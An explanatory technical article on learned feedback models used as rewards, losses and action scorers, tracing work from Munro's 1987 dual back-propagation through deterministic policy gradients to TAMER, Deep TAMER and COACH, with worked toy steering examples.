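# Learned feedback models as loss functions and action scorers

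## What a feedback model is and what it replaces

A feedback model is a neural network that predicts the score a human would give to an action in a particular situation. Engineers use one when a machine has to make a series of decisions, such as how to steer a car or move a robot arm, and nobody can write a formula for making them well. People score a sample of actions, the network learns to reproduce the scores, and its predictions then replace human scores in cases the people never saw. Work of this kind dates from the 2000s and has since spread to robots, language models and image generators.

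The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A state, s, is the information the program has when it chooses an action, perhaps one frame from the front camera of a self-driving car. An action, a, is something the program can do in that state, such as turning the wheel to a certain angle. A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. The reward is a number that arrives after each action. In the standard set-up, a programmer writes the reward rule by hand, for example giving points for progress and deducting them for a collision. The program looks for the policy that earns the highest total reward over time. To find it, the program has to try actions and observe the results, a process called exploration, which is dangerous on a real road.

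Behavioural cloning needs neither a reward nor exploration. An expert drives, a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took, and a network learns to reproduce those actions. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual training objective is the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The method can work well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) mentions a quadrotor that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras worn by a hiker, and a car that steered through local traffic using a single camera.

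The recordings, though, contain only the states an expert gets into. Suppose the cloned policy makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge of the lane. It now has a view of the road that rarely occurs in its training data, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. This mismatch between the states or actions a model trained on and those it meets in use is called covariate shift. In one remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the policy drives, the expert gives the right action for every state the policy reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged data. DAgger requires an expert who can name the right action after the fact, and it requires letting an unfinished policy drive.

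### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

A reward function for driving has to weigh progress, safety, the law, fuel, passenger comfort and the interests of everyone else on the road. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications, ten of which they studied closely. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

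They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function would rank it below a parked one. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it.)

Much of the trouble came from rewarding behavior that usually, but not always, goes with good driving, which Knox and colleagues found in 13 of the 19 publications. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside behaves unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory, which may tune the reward to one algorithm and one test environment.

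More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists sparse or badly shaped rewards as a pervasive limitation. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), designers still generally build driving rewards by hand, and the usual safety term is a yes-or-no collision signal, so the car has to crash to learn what is dangerous. Some researchers now have language models write the reward function, but *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) points out that the result still combines several aims into one number. A feedback model is open to the same criticism because it also outputs one number, but a person weighs the aims in each situation, whereas a programmer has to fix the weights in advance.

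### Scoring an action without knowing the right one

Zhang and colleagues compare human guidance in general to sports coaching, where a coach can improve an athlete whom the coach could never match. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck, Littman and Papakipos, 2019) explains that a person watching a recorded drive finds it hard to name the correct steering angle, because turning a wheel has no effect on the car in the recording. The person can still easily see that the car should be turning more, or the other way. Evaluative feedback grades an action, while corrective feedback gives the direction, and perhaps the size, of the change the action needs.

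In principle the person could grade every action as it happens and so take the place of the reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is usually impractical: it takes too much human effort, and the program has to wait for each answer. Hence the model. Collect triples of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a human score fᵢ, and train a network F to make

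Σᵢ (F(sᵢ, aᵢ) − fᵢ)²

as small as possible. This is ordinary supervised regression. A policy takes in a state and puts out an action, whereas F takes in both and puts out a score. Nothing in the objective requires the actions to be good ones, so a badly judged turn with an honest low score is useful data.

The objective assumes that one action in one state deserves one score, but people do not reliably score that way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid, using a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group; in the third round every dog took the same passable route. Workers gave the first step of that route an average score of +9.8 if they had seen a bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen a passable one and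 −10.8 if they had seen a good one. A network that receives only the state and the action can at best average over such differences. The problem is probably milder when people score a fixed set of recordings, since there is no improving learner to compare against.

A toy case will help with what follows. There is one road state, and the steering action a runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The human score is

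f(a) = 1 − (a − 0.3)²

so the best action is 0.3, a gentle right, with a score of 1. Going straight (a = 0) scores 0.91 and hard left scores −0.69. Assume for now that F has learned this curve exactly.

### Four uses of the trained model

The best-known use of a feedback model is as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the toy case, a program would try angles near the one it usually chooses, say −0.2 and 0.2, receive scores of 0.75 and 0.99 from F, and make the better angle more likely next time. The program needs only these scores, not the slope of F, but it has to act to get them.

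Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this route work for large neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their reward network r̂ gave a number to each step of a clip, and the modelled probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 was

exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ over clip 2)].

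Training adjusted r̂ until these probabilities fitted the recorded choices. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and the human compared new clips of the agent's behaviour. The method used comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Fitting comparisons also worked much better than fitting scores on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the scale of the rewards varied widely.

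With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were less consistent. The program learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. An experiment with backflips best shows the method's purpose. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

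Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, but the policy moved on to behaviour that the reward network had no labels for, and the network's predictions there were wrong. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless identical rallies. Over-optimisation means raising a learned score so far that the true quality falls. In this system, exploration and new labels on the behaviour it found helped protect against it.

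The other uses do without exploration by the learner. Beck and colleagues described all of them side by side for a lane-following car.

When the feedback model is used as a loss, F replaces the squared error in behavioural cloning. The policy π proposes an action, the frozen F scores it, and training minimises −F(s, π(s)). By the chain rule, the change to the policy's weights depends on the slope of F with respect to the action, multiplied by the slope of the action with respect to the weights. If the toy policy goes straight, the slope of F is 0.6, so training pushes the steering to the right. In this example, −F equals (a − 0.3)² − 1, which is the cloning loss for an expert who steered at 0.3, minus a constant. A perfect feedback model therefore trains the policy just as that demonstration would, even if no driver in the data chose that angle.

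An action scorer needs no separate policy. At each decision, the program lists some candidate actions, scores them with F and takes the best. From the list −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, it would choose 0.5, which scores 0.96. A finer list would let it get closer to 0.3 but would take longer to score. TAMER, a framework from the late 2000s for training agents from human feedback, works this way.

Gradient-based action search also runs at the moment of decision, but it doesn't need a list of candidate actions. It starts from one action and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases F. In the toy example, a search that starts at a = 0 and takes steps of 0.25 times the slope moves to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625, halving the remaining error each time. Training a policy through F uses much the same process, but it runs ahead of time over many states and stores the result in the policy's weights,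 while the search must start again for every new frame.

| Use of F | Exploration by the learner | F must be differentiable | Computation at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Yes | No | One pass through the policy |
| Loss for the policy | No | Yes | One pass through the policy |
| Action scorer | No | No | One pass through F per candidate |
| Gradient-based action search | No | Yes | A forward and a backward pass through F per step |

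A method marked "no" in the exploration column still depends on someone having taken a range of actions, including poor ones, because otherwise the scores hold no information about what to avoid. Covariate shift also returns in a new form. F has to extrapolate for any action unlike those that people scored, and a procedure that searches for the highest prediction will tend to select actions that F overrates.

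### What a score can mean

Whether each of these uses is sound depends partly on what the person meant by the number. Researchers have built algorithms on different interpretations of it, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) analyses one algorithm separately for reward labels and advantage labels.

If the score is an immediate reward, it covers only the step just taken, and choosing the top-scoring action can be short-sighted unless reinforcement learning or another planner adds up later rewards. If it is a long-run value, or Q-function, it already includes the expected rewards of taking the action and then following some policy, so the top-scoring action is the right choice when that policy is the best available. Kaufmann and colleagues classify TAMER this way. If the score is an advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues argue from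 the dog experiment, it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state, and it goes out of date as the policy improves. If it is a distance from the right action, as in the toy formula, it measures only how far off the steering was, not the consequences, so an error of 0.2 gets the same score on an empty road as beside a cliff.

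## 1987 to 2016: Training a policy through a learned scorer

Researchers were training policies through learned scorers about two decades before the first systems that learned from human scores. Munro's 1987 paper, *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning*, addressed a limitation of backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error. Backpropagation needs an error for every output of the network. Munro thought it more realistic for a learner to get a single number for its whole response, with no indication of which output was wrong.

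Munro's scheme had two networks. LOWNET, the policy, took in a sensory pattern and put out a motor response. HIGHNET took in both the pattern and the response and predicted the reward, so it had the same form as a feedback model F(s, a), although the rewards came from a formula and not from a person. Munro first trained HIGHNET on random responses (he called this "flailing") by reducing the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. He then froze HIGHNET and trained LOWNET by changing its weights in the direction that raised the predicted reward.

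LOWNET has to be trained through HIGHNET because the real reward depends on unknown details of the environment and cannot be differentiated. HIGHNET's weights are all known, so backpropagation can calculate how each motor output affects the predicted reward.

### The update

LOWNET was in effect minimising the feedback-model loss, −F(s, π(s)). For a policy π_θ with weights θ, the chain rule gives

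dF/dθ = (dF/da at a = π_θ(s)) × (da/dθ)

and each training step adds a small multiple of this product to θ. The first factor is the direction in which the action should move. The second is how the weights move the action. F also has weights, and these have to stay fixed, because otherwise the easiest way to raise the score would be to alter F until it gave every action a high one.

In the toy steering problem, F(a) = 1 − (a − 0.3)², so dF/da = −2(a − 0.3). In the simplest policy, θ is the steering angle itself, so da/dθ = 1. At a = −0.2 the slope is 1.0, so a step of 0.1 times the slope moves the action to −0.1. There the slope is 0.8, so the next step is 0.08.

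| Steps taken | Action | Slope dF/da | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 1 | −0.100 | 0.800 | 0.840 |
| 2 | −0.020 | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.512 | 0.934 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.410 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.107 | 0.997 |

Every step removes a fifth of the remaining error.

A real policy uses the same weights in every state, so da/dθ now matters, and training trades off the scores in different states according to how steep F is in each. Suppose the policy steers at a = θx, where x is some feature of the road image and θ is −0.2. In one state, x is 1 and the best action is 0.3. In another, x is 0.5 and the best action is −0.2, with a score curve of the same shape. The policy steers at −0.2 and −0.1, where the slopes of F are 1.0 and −0.2. Multiplying each slope by da/dθ, which is x, gives 1.0 and −0.1. Their average is 0.45, so a step of 0.1 raises θ to −0.155. The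 first state's score rises by about 0.043 and the second's falls by about 0.005.

### Munro's results

In Munro's first experiment, the input was two true-or-false values, and the two correct outputs were their logical AND and OR. The reward was at most 0.8 and fell with distance from the correct output. HIGHNET found the peak of the reward surface after about 50,000 to 60,000 random responses but did not learn the rest of the surface well.

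LOWNET quickly learned to raise HIGHNET's predictions, but actual rewards rose more slowly. The two inputs with one true and one false value had the highest predictions and the lowest actual rewards. On these inputs, HIGHNET predicted a reward of 0.829 after 20,000 presentations, but the actual reward was 0.264. After 100,000 presentations, the prediction was 0.850, which is more than the task could give, and the actual reward was 0.507.

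The flailing is a likely reason. Munro had found that learning was too slow when he drew responses evenly from the whole range, so he used only the extreme values, −1 and 1. LOWNET's outputs on the two troublesome inputs were around ±0.6 at first and ±0.83 later, and HIGHNET had no training data near those values.

A second experiment added an input that reversed the correct answers. LOWNET learned slowly and failed on one of the eight patterns, where an output stayed at 0.999 instead of −1. HIGHNET predicted a reward of 0.066 for this pattern, close to the actual reward of 0.015. Munro does not explain the failure, but an output of 0.999 is on the flat end of the unit's response curve, where da/dθ is nearly zero, so even a correct dF/da would have little effect.

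### Jordan and Rumelhart's distal teacher

Sometimes a teacher can specify the right outcome but not the action that leads to it. For example, a teacher may know where a robot arm's hand should end up but not which joint angles the controller should set to get it there. Jordan and Rumelhart called this supervised learning with a distal teacher in *Forward Models* (1992), having already published on the idea in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991).

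The clearest short account of the method is by Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*. A forward model, ẑ, first learns to predict the outcome of an action in a state. The controller then acts, a sensor measures the actual outcome z, and backpropagation through the forward model converts the gap between z and the desired outcome z* into a correction for the controller's weights. With one action and one outcome, the correction is proportional to

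(z* − z) × (dẑ/da) × (da/dθ).

The forward model supplies only the middle factor. It could predict every outcome five units too high without affecting the training. If its slope were half the true slope, the controller would still move the right way and stop at the right place, because corrections end when the *measured* error reaches zero. Munro's LOWNET has no such check and stops where the prediction peaks, even if the real peak is elsewhere. A policy trained through a frozen feedback model has the same problem unless a person keeps scoring its new actions.

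Jordan and Jacobs also extended the method to delayed consequences. Their controller pushed a cart to keep a pole upright, and its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had reached the end of its track. The forward model learned to predict the inverse of the time until failure, so good actions got low scores, and the controller learned to lower the prediction. To train the model before a failure occurred, they compared consecutive predictions. If failure is ten steps away now, it should be nine steps away after the next step.

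Munro could train his scorer once and freeze it, because the reward for a response did not depend on what LOWNET did next. Time until failure does depend on the controller's later actions, so Jordan and Jacobs had to train the scorer and controller together, with the scorer learning faster. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs and got stuck in the other two. For comparison, they tried 10,000 weight settings on a grid covering the region where the solutions lay, and only 15 could balance the pole.

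### From reward predictors to Q-functions

Reinforcement learning researchers later made this the basis of a family of algorithms, in which the scorer is a Q-function and goes by the name of critic, while the policy is the actor. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, supplied the theory. A deterministic policy gives one action per state, with no randomness, and they showed that the gradient of its long-run reward J is

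dJ/dθ = average over visited states of [ (dQ/da at a = π_θ(s)) × (da/dθ) ].

This is the update from the toy problem with Q in place of F. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, and the formula has no term for that. According to the theorem, it doesn't need one when Q is the true long-run value of the current policy. Some researchers had believed that no gradient of this kind existed without a model of the environment.

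That result does not carry over to a feedback model trained on grades of the immediate action, because the objective omits how changes in the policy will change the states it reaches.

A Q-function also comes by its training targets differently. Nobody labels it. The program takes an action, receives a reward r, lands in a new state s′, and sets the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. With a reward of 1, a γ of 0.9 and a predicted value of 5 for the next action, the target is 5.5. This is bootstrapping: the network learns partly from its own predictions, and only the rewards tie it to the world.

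*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the version for deep neural networks. The program stores its experience in a large buffer and trains on random samples from it, because successive moments are too similar to make good training batches. Slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic compute the critic's training targets, which makes learning steadier but can slow it down. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the actor's loss as the average of −Q(s, π(s)) over states from the buffer, which is the feedback-model loss with the critic Q as the feedback model.

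A deterministic policy does not explore, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so DDPG collects its data with a noisy copy of the policy. As a side effect, this data can correct the critic. When the actor moves to actions that the critic overrates, the program tries similar actions and receives their actual rewards.

### Sampling instead of differentiating

REINFORCE, the older way to train a policy, treats the scorer as a black box and requires the policy to be random. The policy samples an action, receives a score f, and changes its weights by f times the gradient of that action's log-probability. Statisticians call this gradient the "score function", a term unrelated to human scores.

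Suppose the toy policy draws its steering from a bell curve with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (a + 0.2)/0.01. If the policy samples a = −0.1, the score is 0.84 and the update is 10 × 0.84 = 8.4. If it samples −0.3, the score is 0.64 and the update is −10 × 0.64 = −6.4. The two updates average 1.0, the same slope that differentiation gave in one step, but each is far from 1.0 on its own, and the second has the wrong sign.

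The updates vary more when the policy is less random. With a standard deviation of 0.01, they are about 76 and −74, still averaging 1.0. Silver and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, even though the deterministic gradient is the limit of the random one. Subtracting a typical score first helps a great deal. With 0.75 subtracted, the updates for the wider curve become 0.9 and 1.1. But this example has only one action dimension. If an action has 50 components, they all share a single score, and it takes many samples to find out which of them mattered.

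Silver and colleagues tested this on a problem with a smooth quadratic cost where actions had no later consequences, much like the toy case but with 10, 25 or 50 action dimensions. The deterministic method did better throughout, and by several orders of magnitude at 50 dimensions. This problem favors any method that follows slopes, because its cost has a single minimum. On three standard control tasks with few action dimensions, the deterministic method was only slightly better. It also learned to control a simulated octopus arm with 20 action dimensions in all ten runs.

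REINFORCE has the advantage of needing no slope from the scorer, so it works when a person gives the score directly and when the actions are discrete. F has no derivative with respect to a choice between "left" and "right", or between two words. With a short list of options, training can raise the probability-weighted average of their scores, which is differentiable. Otherwise engineers have to relax the action, for example by feeding F a blend of options weighted by their probabilities. If a scorer was trained only on pure options, blends are outside its training data, much as a response of 0.6 was outside HIGHNET's. Images are already continuous, so they need no relaxation, and preference models now serve as losses for image generators.

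### Right values, wrong slopes

Training a policy through F uses only the derivative dF/da, so adding 100 to every prediction would ruin the model's accuracy without changing the policy's training. The danger is a model that predicts accurately but has the wrong slopes, which can happen because the usual objective fits only the predicted values.

Let the true score be the toy curve f, and suppose the network has learned

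F(a) = f(a) − 0.01 sin(200(a + 0.2)).

This is the right curve with a fine ripple on it. No prediction is wrong by more than 0.01, and at a = −0.2 the prediction is exactly right, 0.75. But the ripple adds −2 to the slope there, so the slope is −1.0 when it should be 1.0. A step of 0.1 takes the steering to −0.3, further from the best action. With much smaller steps, the policy would settle on the nearest crest of the ripple, at about −0.205.

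The same F would still work as an action scorer. Among the candidates −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, it still gives 0.5 the highest score, because the two best scores are 0.05 apart and the ripple can reduce that gap by at most 0.02. So a low error on held-out labels is decent evidence that a model can rank well-separated actions, but much weaker evidence that it can serve as a loss.

Silver and colleagues knew of the problem and warned that following an approximate critic may not move the policy uphill. They derived conditions under which it would, one of which is that the critic minimises the squared error in its slopes. Unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get, so they trained the critic on values instead, arguing that a smooth function with roughly the right values will have roughly the right slopes. That argument fails for the ripple, and how often trained networks resemble the ripple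 is an empirical question.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, made the dependence on slopes precise. They proved that the error in the policy's gradient is at most

L/(1 − γ) × the average size of the critic's slope error at the policy's actions,

where L limits how sharply the policy can respond to changes in its weights. The critic's error in value does not appear. The bound is a worst case, and slope errors that differ at random from state to state should partly cancel when training averages over many states. A systematic error will not cancel.

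They therefore trained the critic on slopes directly. Environments don't provide slopes, so they computed the targets by differentiating through a learned model of the environment's dynamics. Training on slopes alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so they kept the ordinary value error as a second term in the loss. On simulated robot tasks, the method learned at least as fast as all three comparison methods, one of which was identical except that its critic trained only on values. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes, where the critic has to match a distribution of slopes.

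*Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) estimates the critic's slope from the difference between its scores at slightly perturbed actions, instead of differentiating the critic. On the rippled curve, F is 0.831 at −0.1 and 0.649 at −0.3. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 0.91, close to the true slope of 1.0, because the ripple is small compared with the change in score over that distance.

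Human feedback can also provide slope information. A corrective label such as "further right" gives the sign of df/da at the action the person saw, which a plain grade does not.

### Labels on actions the policy would not take

A scorer can also learn the wrong slopes if its data lacks variety. If every training example pairs a state with the action the current policy takes there, the state already determines the action, so the action adds no information. Jordan and Jacobs noticed that their forward model could put arbitrary weights on the action and still predict well, yielding "meaningless derivatives". They hoped that backpropagation would usually find sensible weights, and they used a higher learning rate on the action input to encourage this.

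*Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* (Brody, 1991) showed how this can make training fail even when the scorer keeps learning. In the toy problem, suppose the policy steers at −0.2 and the scorer has been trained only on that action. The straight line F(a) = 0.75 − (a + 0.2) fits the data perfectly, with a slope of −1. The policy moves to −0.3, where the line predicts 0.85 but the true score is 0.64. The smallest change that fits the new data is to lower the whole line by 0.21. This makes the prediction exact again but leaves the slope at −1, so the policy moves on to −0.4. Brody saw networks drift like this until the slope happened to reach zero, and then stop learning while still far from the best action.

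Random noise in the actions breaks the link between state and action, but the scorer must then predict the average effect of future noise, which takes a long time to learn. Brody instead trained a separate model of how the cart and pole move, on examples drawn from all states and actions, and froze it. The scorer rated only the predicted next state, and Brody passed the slope of its score back through the frozen model to the action. Eight of 11 networks learned to balance the pole, most within 100 to 300 failures, compared with 5,000 to 30,000 for Jordan and Jacobs's version.

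Recordings of a single, very consistent driver have the same defect, because a feedback model can fit the grades from the road image alone and ignore the steering. The data must include other actions in similar states, close enough to the policy's own actions to determine how the grade changes around them. Brody got such data by sampling a simulator at will. He expected this to become harder as the number of state variables grew. Outside a simulator, it would require either a device that could place the system in any state or a long period of random actions.

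## 2008 to 2025: Predicting a trainer's score and taking the best-scoring action

Brody's networks could learn without a human because a simulator can detect that a pole has fallen. Many tasks have no such signal, so in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) had a human trainer supply the scores. The trainer watches the program act and approves or disapproves, and a feedback model trained on these judgements serves as the action scorer.

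Earlier programs had also learned from praise. Cobot, a software agent in a text-based virtual world called LambdaMOO, used praise and punishment from users as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike Cobot, a TAMER program has a model of its trainer, so it can keep choosing actions by predicted score after the trainer has left.

### From a key press to a choice of action

In Knox and Stone's experiments, the trainer had one key for approval and one for disapproval. The program treated silence as missing data, since a silent trainer might be satisfied or might have stopped paying attention.

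Each scored action becomes one example for a regression. For the game Tetris, the program described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It described each placement of a piece by how these numbers would change. The model multiplied each change by a weight and added up the results to get the predicted score. When the trainer gave a score h, every weight changed by

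step size × (h − predicted score) × change in that feature.

Suppose all the weights are zero, the program places a piece that creates one hole, and the trainer gives that placement −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on holes becomes −0.1. Any later placement that creates a hole has a lower predicted score, wherever the hole is on the board.

To choose a move, the program worked out the board that each legal placement would produce, predicted a score for each, and took the highest, breaking ties at random. In the steering example, a perfect model gives 0.5 the highest score of the five candidate actions:

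| Steering action | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | −0.69 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the program makes the same choices as it would with the trainer's true scores if the model ranks the actions in the same order, even if its predicted scores are inaccurate. If every score in the table were half as large, the program would still choose 0.5. This is useful because a model that learns in small steps from a few examples may never reach the full size of the trainer's scores.

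Knox and Stone also found that always taking the top-scoring action gave their programs enough exploration. The trainer punishes an unwanted action until its predicted score drops below that of another action, which the program then tries, but this fails if the trainer doesn't punish. Suppose the steering program keeps a separate prediction for each of the five angles, all starting at zero, and tries −0.5 first. It receives 0.36, the prediction for −0.5 rises above zero, and the program never tries anything else. If the trainer gave negative scores to every angle except the best one, the program would try the other angles until it reached 0.5. Even a strict trainer cannot guide the program to a good action that the trainer doesn't know about, and Knox and Stone recommend another form of exploration in that case.

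### Allowing for reaction time

The Tetris program placed less than one piece a second, which gave the trainer time to score each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to reach the top. The Mountain Car program acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had already taken another action by the time the trainer pressed a key.

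Knox and Stone therefore divided each score among several recent actions. They assumed that the trainer had one particular action in mind and gave each recent action a credit equal to the probability that it was the one, so the credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

Suppose a key press arrives just as an action ends. That action started only 0.15 seconds ago, so its credit is zero. The one before it lasted from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds ago, and 0.1 seconds of that falls within the 0.4-second window, so its credit is 0.25. The two actions before that get 0.375 each. If the model's predictions for these three actions are 0.4, 0 and 0.8, the combined prediction is

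0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.4.

If the trainer's score is 1, the error is 0.6, and the regression changes the weights to reduce this shared error.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the Tetris program. After two practice runs each, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. The nearest comparable learning program took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually did far better than TAMER. A genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games, although it learned nothing in the first 500.

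Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the program could improve further. Knox and Stone suspected that the regression's fixed step size was limiting improvement. They also suggested that a weighted sum of the 22 features might express an excellent way of playing but not reproduce a person's scores.

Nineteen people trained the Mountain Car program. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning algorithm known to do well on this task. They tuned one version for total reward over the first three episodes and the other for total reward over 20. On average, the human-trained programs beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five episodes, then performed similarly to it. Results varied considerably between trainers. With the best five, TAMER outperformed both versions of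 Sarsa(λ), and with the worst five it did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Deep TAMER

The Tetris model relied on features that other researchers had already found useful for the game. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that took the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input.

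Fifteen minutes of human scores are too few to train a large network from scratch, so most of the network was trained beforehand. An encoder learned to compress two screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. This step used random play and no human scores. Only a small network on top of the encoder learned from the trainer's scores. It had one output for each of the four possible actions (do nothing, move up, move down and bowl), so a single pass scored all four. This design suits a short list of actions, but the predicted scores have no slope with respect to the action, because the action is not an input.

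Trainers gave a score about once every 25 time steps. To reuse each score, the program stored it in a replay buffer with the actions it might refer to. The program trained on a new score immediately and on a random sample from the buffer every ten steps. Warnell and colleagues also changed the regression so that Deep TAMER compares the score with the prediction for each action separately, instead of with one combined prediction as TAMER does. In the Mountain Car example above, the three errors would be 0.6, 1 and 0.2, each weighted by the action's credit.

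Nine people each trained a program for 15 minutes after a ten-minute practice session. The programs' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's average. Six of the nine programs played better than their trainers. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps. The original TAMER, with nine trainers of its own, also failed.

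This is good evidence that people can train a program to do something they cannot do well themselves. It doesn't show which change to TAMER was responsible, because Warnell and colleagues introduced the network, the buffer and the new regression together. They did test the assumed reaction time. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, and a distribution that favoured shorter delays gave worse results.

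### When the best immediate score is the best action

TAMER and Deep TAMER never add up scores over time. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already considered each action's future effects. For example, a Tetris trainer punishes a hole because it will cause trouble several pieces later, so a program that avoids punishment is in effect planning ahead.

An example from *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows how the method fails without that assumption. From the starting state, going right earns a reward of 10 and then nothing. Going left earns 4 and then, one step later, 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, left is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so it is the better choice. A trainer could score the two actions in several ways:

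| What the trainer's score means | Left | Right | Top-scoring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 4 | 10 | Right |
| Long-run value | 13 | 10 | Left |
| Whether the action was the intended one | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Advantage, while the program usually goes right | 3 | 0 | Left |
| Advantage, once the program usually goes left | 0 | −3 | Left |

Only the trainer who scores immediate reward misleads the program. The same paper compared the algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid with simulated trainers. TAMER learned well when the score meant "this was the intended action", had difficulty when it meant advantage, and failed when it meant immediate reward. Q-learning, which estimates long-run values by adding up rewards, did well with all three kinds of score. The paper also cites behavioural evidence that people don't usually score immediate reward.

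Adding up the scores would correct for a short-sighted trainer, but it causes a problem when the trainer already looks ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that treated human feedback as a reward got into "positive reward cycles", repeating a loop that earned praise. Suppose a program is one step from its goal, and the trainer gives 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step away. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping away and back forever earns 0.9 + 0.729 + …, or about 4.7. A program that maximizes only the next score would go straight to the goal.

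The grid paper argues that Q-learning will learn the intended behaviour from scores of this kind. It assumes that correct actions keep earning scores forever, so the argument does not cover tasks that end at the goal.

### Scores that depend on the learner

When the score is an advantage, it changes as the program improves, as it did in the experiment with virtual dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this lets people use several sensible training strategies. A trainer can praise an action less as it becomes routine, give stronger scores for bigger improvements, or praise a mediocre action while it is still progress and criticise it later.

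Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards and chose a regression that could keep adjusting. The program can still end up choosing a worse action. Suppose it usually takes action A, which is worth 0, and tries B, worth 5, and C, worth 6. The trainer scores B and C at about 5 and 6. The program adopts C, and the trainer's praise for C tapers off because C is no longer an improvement. Once the prediction for C drops below 5, the program switches to B, whose old score is still in the model. The trainer will correct this, but only if they are still watching. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER unlearned behaviour in this way in their work with a robot.

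Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the trainer. It adjusts the policy directly with the REINFORCE update, using a score that a person supplies. The update is right on average if the score equals the action's long-run value minus any amount that depends only on the state. An advantage meets this condition, because it is the long-run value minus the policy's average value in that state. The trainer can therefore raise the standard as the program improves without misdirecting the training. To do this correctly, the trainer would have to know the program's current policy, but in practice the trainer can only estimate it from the program's behaviour.

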